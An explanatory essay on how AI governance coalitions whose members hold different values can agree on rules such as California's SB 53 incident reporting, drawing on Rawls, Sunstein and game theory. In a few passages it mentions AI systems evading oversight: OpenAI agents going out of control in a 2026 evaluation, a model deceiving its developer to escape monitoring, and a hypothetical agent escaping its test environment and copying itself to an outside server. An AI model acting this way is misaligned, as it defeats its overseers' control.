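# What members of an AI governance coalition need to share

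## What is an AI governance coalition, and what can its members share?

An AI governance coalition is a set of separate actors who coordinate to influence how companies build and use frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The actors may be governments, companies, unions, churches, campaign groups or researchers. Each keeps its own aims and can leave. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017), a review of sociological research, defines a coalition as distinct organisations that pool resources to pursue shared goals. Partners in AI politics can agree on less than this definition implies. Some share little beyond an interest in the next vote, and others share a goal but argue over how to reach it.

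Frontier AI attracts unlikely partners because it affects many different things people care about: jobs, electricity bills, children's use of chatbots, biological weapons, rivalry with China and, for some, human survival. On 15 September 2026, the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington gathering of people alarmed by the pace of AI, brought together Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Both warned of the power of tech "oligarchs" and called for urgent legislation, according to an analysis in the Hindustan Times. Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, had announced a third guest, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic.

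Two weeks later, OpenAI, the investors Blackstone and SoftBank, and the data centre operator QTS formed a very different alliance with five building-trades unions, called the American Infrastructure Alliance (Nichols, 2026, *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*). It plans to campaign in seven states to prevent bans on new data centres.

### Campaigns, standing bodies and agreements between governments

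A campaign presses somebody else, usually a legislature, to adopt a rule. In November 2026, days after the US midterm elections, more than 50 civil rights, consumer and tech accountability groups wrote to the Democratic leaders in Congress. Bolden lists their conditions for anyone chosen to chair a key committee in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*: support binding AI rules, protect stronger state laws from federal override, and refuse money from the tech industry's political committees. The signatories can't impose these conditions and can only try to make ignoring them politically damaging. Some campaigns last for a single protest, and others become named alliances that run for years.

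A standing multi-stakeholder body has members from at least two of government, business, civil society and academia, and the members make the decisions themselves. Raymond and DeNardis (2015), in *Multistakeholderism*, give a stricter definition, in which two or more classes of actors govern a matter they regard as public, under procedural rules that divide authority among them. They count four classes (states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society), which allows eleven combinations. Associations of firms and arrangements made only by states don't meet their definition. They give ICANN, which administers the internet's domain names, as an example of a single dominant organisation with several kinds of participant. They also found that bodies called "multi-stakeholder" differ widely in who holds authority over whom, so readers can learn little from the label alone about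 who decides.

The third kind is an agreement between governments. Scholars of international relations call the more settled agreements regimes. *Integrating theories of international regimes* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 2000) uses the standard definition of a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which the parties' expectations converge in one area. Its examples include nuclear non-proliferation and the protection of the ozone layer. For AI, more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. LaForge and Orr want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies meet common safety requirements. They also propose that governments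 share a system for reporting incidents.

One kind of coalition can turn into another. The Stanley Foundation's *A Multistakeholder Governance Agenda*, a brief on a 2016 conference of policymakers and experts, treats mobilising and governing as two ends of one spectrum, because someone still has to carry out what a successful campaign wins. But the kinds probably differ in how much agreement they need. Campaigners can agree on one demand and part once they have won it, while members of a standing body have to keep making decisions, often on questions nobody foresaw when they joined. Governments also have no higher authority that will reliably make other governments keep their word.

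### Four members and one rule

Suppose a union, a church federation, an AI safety nonprofit and an AI company are each considering whether to back a rule that would require AI developers to report serious incidents to a public authority within 15 days.

The union represents people who work alongside AI systems in hospitals and warehouses. It wants incident reports, as it wants accident reports, so that its members know what can hurt them and its negotiators have evidence. The church federation believes that those who cause harm owe the truth to the people they harmed, and that withholding it does the most damage to people with no lawyer. The nonprofit's staff worry that developers will lose control of a very capable system, and they hope that reports of smaller failures will give warning of a large one. The company already investigates its own incidents. It wants its rivals to bear the same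 cost, and it would rather accept this rule than a stricter one.

The four disagree on other subjects. The union wants limits on automation, which the company sells. The nonprofit would stop the company's next training run if it could. The church federation has doubts about a movement that talks so much about future catastrophe and, in its view, too little about people in trouble now.

The four are invented, but the rule has a close real counterpart. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer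 Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists registered supporters including the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU, AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute, and Anthropic, but no churches.

### From a shared outlook to a shared procedure

A shared basis is whatever all members accept and rely on to cooperate. Possible bases range roughly from thick to thin, and a thicker basis includes more of what each member believes.

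| Shared basis | What the members have in common | The four members' version |
|---|---|---|
| Moral outlook | A view of what is good and what people owe one another | Human dignity limits what anyone may build |
| General principles | Broad standards whose application stays open | Developers must answer for the harm their systems do |
| Concrete policy | A specific measure | Developers report serious incidents within 15 days |
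| Goal or feared outcome | A state of the world to bring about or to prevent | No disaster that earlier reports could have averted |
| Matching interests | An arrangement from which each gains, whatever it thinks right | The union gets evidence and the company gets rivals under the same duty |
| Procedure | A way of deciding, whatever the decision turns out to be | Three votes out of four settle the joint position |

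The order is only rough, since a shared fear can unite people more strongly than a shared principle. People who share a thick basis don't necessarily share the thinner ones. Two members of one congregation with the same moral outlook, for example, can disagree about whether 15 days is reasonable.

People who share a goal can disagree about policy. In September 2026 many members of Congress wanted to restrain dangerous AI, and the Hindustan Times analysis describes their proposals as a "hodgepodge". Sanders and a House colleague wanted to ban "superintelligent" AI, a term they left vague. Another House bill would have required outside evaluators and let the Commerce Department suspend models that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed making developers submit their models to the government for testing. In California,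 the disagreement was over the details of a single bill. The state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told legislators that they shared the goal of safe and responsible AI, but opposed SB 53 unless it was amended. They objected to the 15-day deadline, among other things. They granted that the period might be reasonable, but wanted flexibility because a company may not know all the facts by then.

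Agreement on principles also leaves room for disagreement. By July 2026 the heads of three rival developers, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three favoured independent testing and a body led by the United States. They disagreed about the federal government's role, which is a major question for regulation.

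People also back the same policy for unrelated reasons. In the late nineteenth century, three American organisations campaigned together against adulterated food. The Farmers' Alliance feared big business in the East. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union believed that impure food led to diseased appetites and drinking. The National Consumers' League argued that women had to act because protecting the household was their responsibility. The sociologist Jeffrey Haydu concluded that these different interpretations helped broaden the coalition. Van Dyke and Amos, who take the case from him, add that his finding contradicts most of the research, in which similar ideologies help coalitions form. They suggest that loose alliances need less similarity than close ones. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for cases where parties endorse the same principles, each on its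 own moral grounds. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used "incompletely theorized agreement" for agreement on a result without agreement on the theory behind it.

Members may also support the same policy but interpret it differently. In the invented case, they disagree about what "serious" means. The union would count an injury on a warehouse floor, the nonprofit would count a near miss, and the company would prefer to count only grave harm that has already happened. California's legislators had to choose a definition. Under theirs, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke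 it. According to the Assembly committee, amendments to address opponents' concerns had narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm.

Members whose interests match need not agree about what is right, or even want the same thing. In the American Infrastructure Alliance, for example, OpenAI needs computing capacity, QTS needs sites, and the electricians' president, Kenneth Cooper, told Nichols that blanket bans would threaten "good middle-class jobs". Each side gets what it wants from the same building. Political theorists call such a settlement a modus vivendi if rivals accept it only because, given the current distribution of power, it serves them better than conflict. Interests can match on one question and not on another. The Iron Workers' international union belongs to the alliance with OpenAI, while a district council of iron workers in California registered support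 for SB 53, which puts duties on companies like OpenAI.

A coalition based only on a shared procedure needs the least agreement on substance, because its members have not yet agreed on any outcome. Members still take on a substantial commitment. If the four settle their joint position by vote, the church federation may one day have to sign a statement it voted against, or leave. It would need a reason to stay, perhaps a belief that the vote was fair or the hope of winning the next one.

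### Three tests of success

A coalition can succeed by forming, by surviving shocks, or by changing what powerful actors do, and it may do one of these without the others. Two fields of research make much the same distinctions. Van Dyke and Amos review the formation, longevity and success of movement coalitions separately, and they found far more work on formation than on success. Hasenclever and colleagues, who study states, ask how regimes arise, how well they withstand outside challenges, and whether their rules affect behaviour.

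It is easy to see whether a coalition has formed, for example by checking whether the four have signed a joint letter. It is harder to judge whether it can survive a shock such as a lost election, a veto or a scandal, because a coalition may last five years without facing one. The four would be tested if the company had a serious incident and the union wanted to publicise it.

The third test is the most difficult, because compliance with a rule is weak evidence that the rule changed anyone's behaviour. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with their treaties, but argued that this is often because the treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. The same may be true of SB 53. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers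 already followed, so even perfect compliance might show very little about the law's effect.

Anthropic also replied to this in its letter, arguing that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. If that is right, one should compare companies' conduct under the law with what they would have done later under competitive pressure, not with what they did in 2025. That comparison is fair, but nobody can observe what companies would have done without the law.

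The gaps in a rule are easier to check. In 2026 OpenAI's agents went out of control in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. California had enacted its reporting law the previous autumn, but according to a Hindustan Times analysis, the law did not apply because the agents misbehaved during an evaluation designed to elicit bad behaviour.

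## Can people who disagree on values agree on the same rules?

In the invented example, the union, the church federation, the nonprofit and the company all back a 15-day reporting rule, so people with different values can agree on a rule. It is less clear how well such an agreement will hold up if one member grows stronger and loses its reason to cooperate, or if an incident occurs that nobody had in mind when they signed. The two best-known theories of agreement under disagreement, by Rawls and Sunstein, differ on what people should try to agree on. Rawls looked for principles that people with rival philosophies could share, while Sunstein thought they would often do better to agree on decisions without settling the principles behind them.

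### Overlapping consensus

*The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) is about whole democracies, whose citizens hold conflicting religions and philosophies. Rawls believed they always would, because only an oppressive state could make everyone accept a single one. He therefore looked for a "political conception of justice", a set of principles for a democracy's main institutions, including its basic rights, that takes no position on the meaning or purpose of life. He built it from ideas he thought democratic citizens already knew, such as society as a fair system of cooperation between free and equal people.

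Rawls's model case has three kinds of supporter. Religious believers accept the shared principles because their faith teaches that belief must be free. Followers of Kant or Mill derive the same liberties from a philosophy of autonomy or individuality. The third group has no complete philosophy but thinks that the political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. Rawls compared the principles to theorems that follow from different premises, and nobody has to give up the belief that their own premises are the true ones.

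Rawls argued that each group must hold the principles on moral grounds so that it would still support them if it became dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would have failed this test. Both believed that rulers had a duty to suppress heresy, so toleration between them could only be a modus vivendi. Believers whose faith itself requires toleration have no such reason to abandon it when they win a majority.

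The company in the example would probably fail too. If it outgrew the rivals it wants the rule to bind, it would lose its reason to oppose repeal. The church federation's reason, the duty to tell victims the truth, would hold however powerful the federation became. The union and the nonprofit are harder to place, because each has an interest in the reports as well as a moral case for them. So the four have at most a partial overlapping consensus. A filing deadline is also much narrower than what Rawls had in mind. "Developers must answer for the harm their systems do" comes closer, though it is still far from a conception of justice for a whole society. Later writers who apply his term to technology usually use it more loosely, to mean that people support the same norm for different reasons.

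Rawls expected agreement only among doctrines he called "reasonable", a word he explained in a late essay reprinted in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism* (2005). Reasonable people treat others as equals, offer them fair terms, and keep to those terms if others do, even when breaking them would benefit them. They also accept that people can weigh the same evidence and values conscientiously and still disagree, so they would not use political power to suppress other reasonable views. An orthodox believer who relies on the authority of the Bible or the Church can meet this standard, but fundamentalists who put religious truth above fair cooperation and supporters of autocracy can't. Rawls called their doctrines politically unreasonable and did not try to win them over. He thought they could keep to a democratic constitution only as a modus vivendi.

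Rawls's theory is more modest than it first sounds, because everyone inside the consensus has already accepted fair cooperation with people who think differently. It offers little help to a coalition that needs the cooperation of an authoritarian government or a company that would break fair terms for profit. Rawls was also concerned mainly with conflicts between doctrines, which he separated from conflicts of interest and honest differences of judgement. Much of the disagreement in AI politics is of the other two kinds. The union and the company disagree about who gains from automation, and the church federation and the nonprofit disagree partly about how likely a catastrophe is.

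### Agreeing on a formula or agreeing on a case

Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, doubted that shared principles could do so much. He pointed out that people disagree about justice as well as about the good life, and that many distrust abstractions. Judges still have to decide many disputes quickly, alongside colleagues whose philosophies they reject. Sunstein observed that they often do so through incompletely theorized agreements, in which the parties have not worked out every step from a general theory to a concrete conclusion. He described several forms of these agreements, and the two most relevant here are almost opposites.

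People sometimes agree on an abstract principle but disagree about how to apply it. They accept that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, or support racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. Sunstein thought that such agreements had made it possible to write constitutions in Eastern Europe and to create large regulatory agencies in the United States. American legislators could agree that regulation should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety" and leave officials who had not taken part in the agreement to decide what those phrases required.

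Sunstein was more interested in the reverse case, where people agree on a particular result, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, but not on the theory behind it. People can vote for the same law protecting endangered species, some because they believe people have duties to nature, others because the species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant may yield a medicine. Drivers can likewise accept a speed limit of 60 miles per hour without any theory of criminal punishment. Sunstein recommended staying at the lowest level of abstraction that will settle the matter. He thought this was respectful as well as convenient, because a judge who decides a case narrowly need not attack the losing side's deepest commitments.

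People also sometimes agree on a mid-level principle, such as a ban on racial discrimination, but disagree about both the theory that justifies it and how it applies to particular cases.

Suppose the four members adopt the rule "AI developers shall promptly report serious incidents." They could all sign it quickly without settling their disagreement about which incidents are serious. An official who took no part in their discussions might eventually decide that for them.

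Suppose they start from a case instead. An AI system in a hospital recommends the wrong dose of a drug, two patients are seriously injured, and the developer tells nobody for three months. All four agree that the developer should have reported this within 15 days. The union is thinking of the nurses who relied on the system, and the church federation is thinking of the patients' families. The nonprofit is thinking of what the failure reveals about the model, and the company is thinking of a competitor that saved money by keeping quiet. They can agree that the delay was wrong without discussing these reasons.

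A month later, an AI agent at another company gets out of its test environment and copies itself to an outside server. Engineers shut it down within the hour and nobody is hurt. The nonprofit thinks the rule was meant for warnings like this one. The union has no injured member, the church federation can't name a victim to whom anyone owes the truth, and the company sees paperwork about an accident that did no damage. Each of them agreed about the hospital for a different reason, so that agreement doesn't help them decide this case.

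Members who agree on the wording of a rule can put off arguing about what it covers, and members who agree on how to decide a particular case can put off arguing about what the rule is for. A campaign to pass one bill may never have either argument, but a standing body will probably have both within its first year.

### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

Writers on this subject often cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted on 10 December 1948. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain gave the most famous account of how people with radically different beliefs had agreed on it. In V. Bradley Lewis's retelling, Maritain said they could agree on which rights to protect "provided no one asks us why".

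In a passage from 1949 that Charles Taylor later quoted, Maritain wrote that he was quite certain his own way of justifying human rights was the only one with a firm foundation in truth. He still agreed on practical convictions with people who were equally certain of a rival justification.

The passage comes from his introduction to a volume on a survey of thinkers' views on human rights, which UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, carried out in 1947 and 1948. The volume printed 30 responses and a report that set out supposedly common principles. The anthropologist Goodale went back to the archives for *Letters to the Contrary* and found 22 more responses and a set of substantive refusals. Many of the people UNESCO approached were sceptical, confused or incredulous about a new declaration of rights. Critics on the left in particular thought the framework belonged to the eighteenth century.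 Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, declined because he thought the time for general resolutions about liberty was over. Others were more hopeful. The UNESCO Courier quotes the response of the Indian poet and politician Humayun Kabir, who said that divergent conceptions of human rights were "gone for good".

Scholars who rediscovered the survey in the 1990s sometimes cited it as proof that the principles behind human rights exist in every culture. Goodale finds that implausible. It is also unclear how much Maritain could have known about the bargaining. The historian Samuel Moyn, in *On the champions of human rights*, says that Maritain was not directly involved in making the Declaration, although he had argued publicly for its principles since 1942.

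The history still supports a limited version of Maritain's claim. Governments adopted a common list of rights while the thinkers UNESCO consulted disagreed about its foundations, and some disagreed about whether to have a list at all. But the history doesn't show that each tradition endorsed the list on its own moral grounds, which an overlapping consensus would require. Voting for the Declaration also created no legal duty to obey it, so a government could support it without any deep reason.

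In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, a paper for a workshop in Bangkok, Taylor (1996) tried to work out what a better-founded agreement would need. He separated norms of conduct from the justifications people give for them, and believed that civilisations could agree on the norms while continuing to disagree about why they were right. But he also saw that the wording of a norm may already contain somebody's justification, a difficulty that Maritain's remark does not address.

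Taylor's example was the word "right". "I have a right to life" expresses much the same norm as "It is wrong to kill me", but it also makes the protection something like a possession, which I can in principle waive and which I help enforce. In Europe this legal idea developed alongside a philosophy in which individuals come first and political authority rests on their consent. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, and others who shared his view objected to the legal culture as well as the philosophy, because they thought it dissolved communities. Jack Donnelly, a scholar of human rights, proposed "human dignity" as the universal value. Yasuaki Onuma replied that "dignity" came from the same Western tradition, and preferred to speak of spiritual and material well-being, which Taylor thought might be too vague. Taylor concluded that people may never find a neutral name for the underlying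 values, but can do without one if they agree on how to behave. He suspected that both the legal forms and the philosophy would have to change in the process.

The Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996), a report on the workshop, gives one of Taylor's more promising examples: Buddhist reverence for life and Western humanism are very different outlooks, but both support protecting human life. Equality between men and women was a harder case. Taylor advised campaigners not to present it as a radical break with a society's past, for fear of a fundamentalist backlash. Another participant, Donald Emmerson, objected that an authoritarian state leaves little room for the open discussion that such a consensus depends on.

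Anyone who drafts a coalition's documents faces a small version of Taylor's difficulty. If the preamble to the reporting rule described incidents as early signs that humanity was losing control of its machines, the shared text would include the nonprofit's own justification for the rule. The other three would have to accept that justification or leave, even though they did not object to the 15 days.

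### Three proposals for AI

Taylor was writing about civilisations, and the closest work on AI also deals with East and West. In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) argue that people usually underestimate how much of the mistrust between these regions comes from misunderstanding rather than real disagreement. They drew on a workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan.

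Privacy was one of their examples. In November 2019 the Chinese Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps for failing to meet data privacy standards, yet Western commentators often assume that China cares little about privacy. Chinese observers tend to equate "the West" with the United States and overlook how much European privacy law differs from American law. China's social credit system was a collection of separate schemes, but Western accounts often describe it as a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens. Language makes these misunderstandings worse, since Chinese researchers usually read English but few English-speaking researchers read Chinese.

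These examples show that the misunderstandings exist, but the paper doesn't measure how much mistrust would remain if everyone were well informed. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep differences will remain, for instance over the relationship between the individual and the state and how closely civil and military sectors should work together.

Their second argument, which does not depend on the first, is that even people who really do disagree about ethics can settle practical norms, and that they don't need common norms for everything. Different regions might reasonably set different standards for AI in healthcare. Agreement matters much more for military systems that could escalate a conflict faster than people can react, or for products that one region builds and another uses. As evidence that practical agreement is possible, they mention the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The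 treaty does show that countries with different philosophies can agree on a ban, but it is an awkward example because the nuclear-armed states, which would have had to give up their weapons, stayed away from the negotiations.

Two AI policy researchers noticed that colleagues who worked on present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, had drifted apart from those who worried about far more capable systems in the future. In 2021, they suggested that the two groups use incompletely theorized agreements, but only if the underlying disagreement looks intractable, at least for the time available, and a shared practical problem needs urgent attention.

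They named four areas where both groups might support the same policies:

- Norms for publishing research that others could misuse. One group might fear new tools for criminals, and the other the eventual open release of very dangerous systems.
- International regulation of military AI, where people from both groups had already campaigned together.
- Protection of public debate against AI-generated disinformation, since a badly informed society handles both present and future problems poorly.
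- Limits on technology that lets companies or governments steer what people see and do. This matters to critics of surveillance today, and also to people who fear that some future regime could make its values permanent.

Their case for unity rests on the assumption that policymakers listen more to a united community than to scattered groups. They gave three historical examples. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between specialists damaged the field of nanotechnology. Biologists, by contrast, met at Asilomar in 1975 and set common standards for work on recombinant DNA, and a network of technical and social scientists helped prepare the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. The missile example fits the argument imperfectly, because those scientists had a new theory of how deterrence worked and spread it among officials in Washington and Moscow. They may have succeeded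 because they shared that theory, and Sunstein's kind of agreement doesn't require a shared theory.

The two researchers conceded that this kind of agreement has three limits. It can be brittle, because nobody has worked out how far it extends, and a change in the technology may suddenly reveal that the parties want different things. It is also a stopgap, and colleagues who settle early on one policy may never have the conversation that would have led them all to prefer another. Finally, if they draft carelessly, they may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development". The researchers thought this would be the worst outcome, because the phrase would discourage argument about principles without producing any policy. Their remedy was to tie every agreement to specific, workable measures.

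They treated agreement without theory as a temporary measure, with deeper debate to follow. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) doubt that such debate would end in agreement. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, reject the assumption, common in their field, that rational people with enough time and information would eventually come to share the same values. They argue that some disagreements seem to survive any amount of education and discussion, so it makes more sense to manage the conflict than to wait for it to end. Societies already do this with courts, legislatures, property law and habits of compromise. People may obey a ruling they dislike because they accept the court's authority, the state would force them, the system benefits them, or things have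 always worked that way.

Leibo and colleagues argue that even preventing human extinction, a goal that might seem to need no shared values, raises disagreements about values. Almost anyone can accept the goal as a slogan, but to turn it into a plan, people have to decide what sacrifices are acceptable now, which aspects of human life they must preserve, and whose idea of a good future to follow. Even if they agree on the sacrifices, each party is tempted to let the others make them. Leibo and colleagues think AI safety researchers have neglected these problems.

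Their account fits a country better than a coalition. A citizen who loses a court case is still subject to the court, and the police can enforce its ruling, whereas a church federation that loses a vote in a voluntary alliance can leave. Of the four reasons for obedience, a coalition can't use the second and, when new, has very little of the fourth, so it has to rely on members who accept its procedures or gain from them.

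### Are such norms too thin or too fragile?

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues try to answer two objections from philosophers of information ethics. Wong warned in 2009 that a norm designed to suit every justification may become "thin", with no moral content left. Søraker considered in 2006 whether agreements reached on pragmatic grounds may be fragile because they lack a substantial basis. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues follow Søraker's own answer and reply that a norm should be more robust if several traditions support it independently, because if one justification fails, the others remain.

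Whether the reply works depends on how many supporters the reporting rule can lose without failing. Suppose that each of the four members supports the rule for a separate reason, and that each reason has a 90 per cent chance of lasting the next five years, independently of the others. The chance that all four last is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, and the chance that at least three last is about 95 per cent. If the members instead shared a single reason with the same 90 per cent chance, they would stay or leave together, so the chance of keeping all four would be 90 per cent.

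So different reasons make the rule more durable in a coalition that can lose a member (95 per cent against 90), but they give it more ways to fail if every member has a veto or one is indispensable. The numbers are invented, and real reasons are rarely independent: a recession that made everyone worry about the cost of regulation could weaken several at once. Still, the example shows that the objection and the reply can both be right, because they can apply to different coalitions.

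ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also limit their reply to norms that each side can justify from within its own outlook, which is close to Rawls's demand for moral grounds. They share Wong's concern about cases where cultures agree for reasons with little moral content, or where one culture uses pragmatic arguments to press its own values on the rest. Their example of success is human rights, and they rely on Taylor's analysis for it. Taylor was more tentative. He described a consensus that he thought possible, attributed his confidence partly to his optimistic nature, and said it was not yet clear exactly what the parties would agree on.

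Adding justifications for an abstract norm doesn't make it more specific. Many traditions could endorse the sentence "AI should benefit humanity", and an engineer still couldn't work out from it what to do. Leibo and colleagues make a further criticism, using terms from the philosopher Michael Walzer. A "thick" morality is the detailed ethical life of a particular community, and a "thin" one consists of abstract principles that supposedly hold everywhere. They argue that anyone who writes down a thin principle for AI brings in assumptions from some thick tradition, usually their own. If they are right, thin norms may also lack the neutrality that was their main attraction.

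However, a rule can make detailed demands even when it rests on little agreement about reasons. SB 53 sets exact deadlines, and its supporters never had to agree on a philosophy. Sunstein's speed limit is the same kind of rule. The objection is strongest against broad declarations of principle, and the remedy is to agree on something specific, as the two policy researchers recommended. But AI changes quickly, and a detailed rule may fit only the systems and accidents its drafters had in mind, whereas a vague principle can outlast several generations of technology because it commits nobody to much.

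### What happens when a new case arrives

The best argument for thicker agreement is that people who share only a rule have no common way to decide cases its wording doesn't settle. Rawls called agreement on a conception of justice "worthless" unless the parties also agree on how to reason about it and what counts as evidence. Otherwise they can't tell what it demands in a particular situation or whether anyone has met its requirements.

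The Hugging Face incident fell outside SB 53 because it happened during an evaluation. Someone who supported the law as an early warning system could call that exemption a serious gap, while someone who supported it as a duty to disclose actual harm could say the law had worked as written. They agree on what the law says but have no common purpose to help them decide whether legislators should change it.

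One answer is for the four members to agree on a little more, though far less than a whole philosophy. They might state that the purpose of reporting is to help others prevent the same failure. That would settle the case of the escaped agent in the nonprofit's favour, since a failure that hurt no one could hurt someone if it happened again. But the company would have to report more than it wanted to, and the church federation would have to accept a purpose that leaves out what developers owe to the people they have hurt. Stating a purpose would therefore reopen the disagreement the members avoided when they signed the rule.

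Rawls suggested sharing methods of inquiry, limited to common sense and uncontroversial science. This should help with many ordinary incidents, where engineers can establish what went wrong. It helps less with the questions that divide AI researchers most. The two policy researchers noted that their colleagues differ over what evidence is admissible, including whether the failures of present systems are small examples of what more powerful ones will do. The science on that question is controversial, so it falls outside Rawls's limit.

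Members also can't always keep quiet about their convictions. Rawls admitted that if someone insists a question, such as the salvation of a people, is so fundamental that it justifies civil strife, the others may have to say openly that they disagree, though they should assert no more of their own beliefs than they need to. Similarly, a nonprofit convinced that the next training run could kill everyone may support incident reporting, but it can't regard that as enough, and sooner or later its partners will have to tell it that they judge the danger differently.

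Sunstein's judges need less agreement because they can reason by analogy from earlier decisions and they sit in courts whose authority the losing side already accepts. When reasoning doesn't settle a case, a majority of the judges can still decide it, and the decision stands. A new coalition has no body of precedent and no court. If its members want to leave their reasons unspoken, they need to agree beforehand on who will decide what the rule means, and to accept that the decision may go against them.

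## Can rivals cooperate when all they share is an interest?

The company in the invented coalition backs incident reporting only because it serves its interests. Much of the cooperation people hope for on frontier AI would have the same basis, above all between the United States and China, whose governments disagree about how to run a country and both want to lead in the technology. Rawls thought that such an arrangement, a modus vivendi, was bound to be unstable. Several philosophers disagree, and the Cold War offers evidence for both sides.

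### How long a modus vivendi lasts

Rawls's typical example of cooperation based only on interests was a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Prudent negotiators look for terms that neither state can gain by breaking, and make sure that both know it. Each state then keeps the treaty because doing so serves its national interest, including its interest in a reputation for honouring treaties. But each is still ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense, and may do so when conditions change. Rawls thought the same was true of a society whose members had only their interests in common. A well-designed constitution could help by having ambitious people check one another, but he believed the society's survival would still depend on luck.

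John Gray, a British political philosopher, thought Rawls asked for too much. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he argued that people can live well in many incompatible ways and that we can't rank them all by reason, so we should use politics to seek terms of peace between them. On this view, such a modus vivendi is a proper aim of politics, not a poor substitute for justice.

John Horton objected that Rawls described the parties as if they watched only the balance of power. People usually keep a settlement for a mixture of reasons, including habit, dislike of violence and a sense that the terms are fair enough. Fabian Wendt argued that some of these reasons are moral. Someone who thinks the terms are unjust may still accept them for the sake of peace, and that reason can remain when her side grows stronger.

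These are good replies for the union and the nonprofit, which have moral reasons as well as interests. They are weaker for the company, because Horton and Wendt defend the modus vivendi partly by making it depend on more than interest. Political scientists such as Adam Przeworski offer a defence that also works for selfish parties. They argue that a party that loses an election hands over power because it may expect to win a later one and to lose more by fighting than by waiting. A democracy can survive repeated shifts in power because the shifts are reversible.

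Rawls also thought that a modus vivendi could turn into something better. People might accept toleration at first because they were tired of fighting and later come to value it for itself, since most of them hold their larger beliefs loosely enough to adapt.

Moral agreement can also be unstable. In *The Fragility of Consensus*, Thrasher and Vallier (2013) treat stability as a problem of mutual assurance. People who sincerely want to keep fair terms may refuse to do so unless they are confident that others will keep them too. Rawls expected this confidence to come from public reason, the practice of arguing about basic political questions in terms everyone can accept. Thrasher and Vallier think this requires more consensus than a modern democracy will have, and they propose a less direct form of assurance.

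A later paper, *The Instability of John Rawls's "Stability for the Right Reasons"* (2017), uses game theory to reach a harsher result. If common knowledge is even slightly incomplete, an arbitrarily small number of people who break the rules can destabilise a society of the kind Rawls hoped for. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

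The church federation might leave the coalition because it had begun to doubt the other members, even if its own views had not changed. By contrast, rivals who have never trusted each other at least know that they need evidence.

### The arithmetic of restraint

Suppose two governments each promise not to train AI systems above an agreed size, and each decides every year whether to keep its promise. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. If both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, that government gets 5 and the other gets 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In any single year, a government does better by cheating whether the other keeps its promise (5 rather than 3) or breaks it (1 rather than 0), so both cheat and each gets 1.

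Repetition can change the result. Suppose each government keeps its promise until the other breaks it, and never keeps it again after that. Let *w* be the weight a government puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's. Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating is worth 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*) in total. Restraint is at least as good as cheating when *w* is at least 0.5. A government with a *w* of 0.9 would get 30 from restraint and 14 from cheating. An agreement between such governments is self-enforcing, because each does better by keeping it even without an outside enforcer.

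Restraint is harder when cheating brings a larger gain or takes longer to detect. If cheating goes undetected for two years, the cheater collects two years of gains before the other side reacts.

| Yearly payoff for cheating | Years in which the cheater collects it | Lowest *w* at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2 | about 0.71 |
| 9 | 2 | about 0.87 |

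In general, if the prize is *T* and the other side takes *k* years to react, restraint holds when *w* to the power *k* is at least (*T* − 3)/(*T* − 1).

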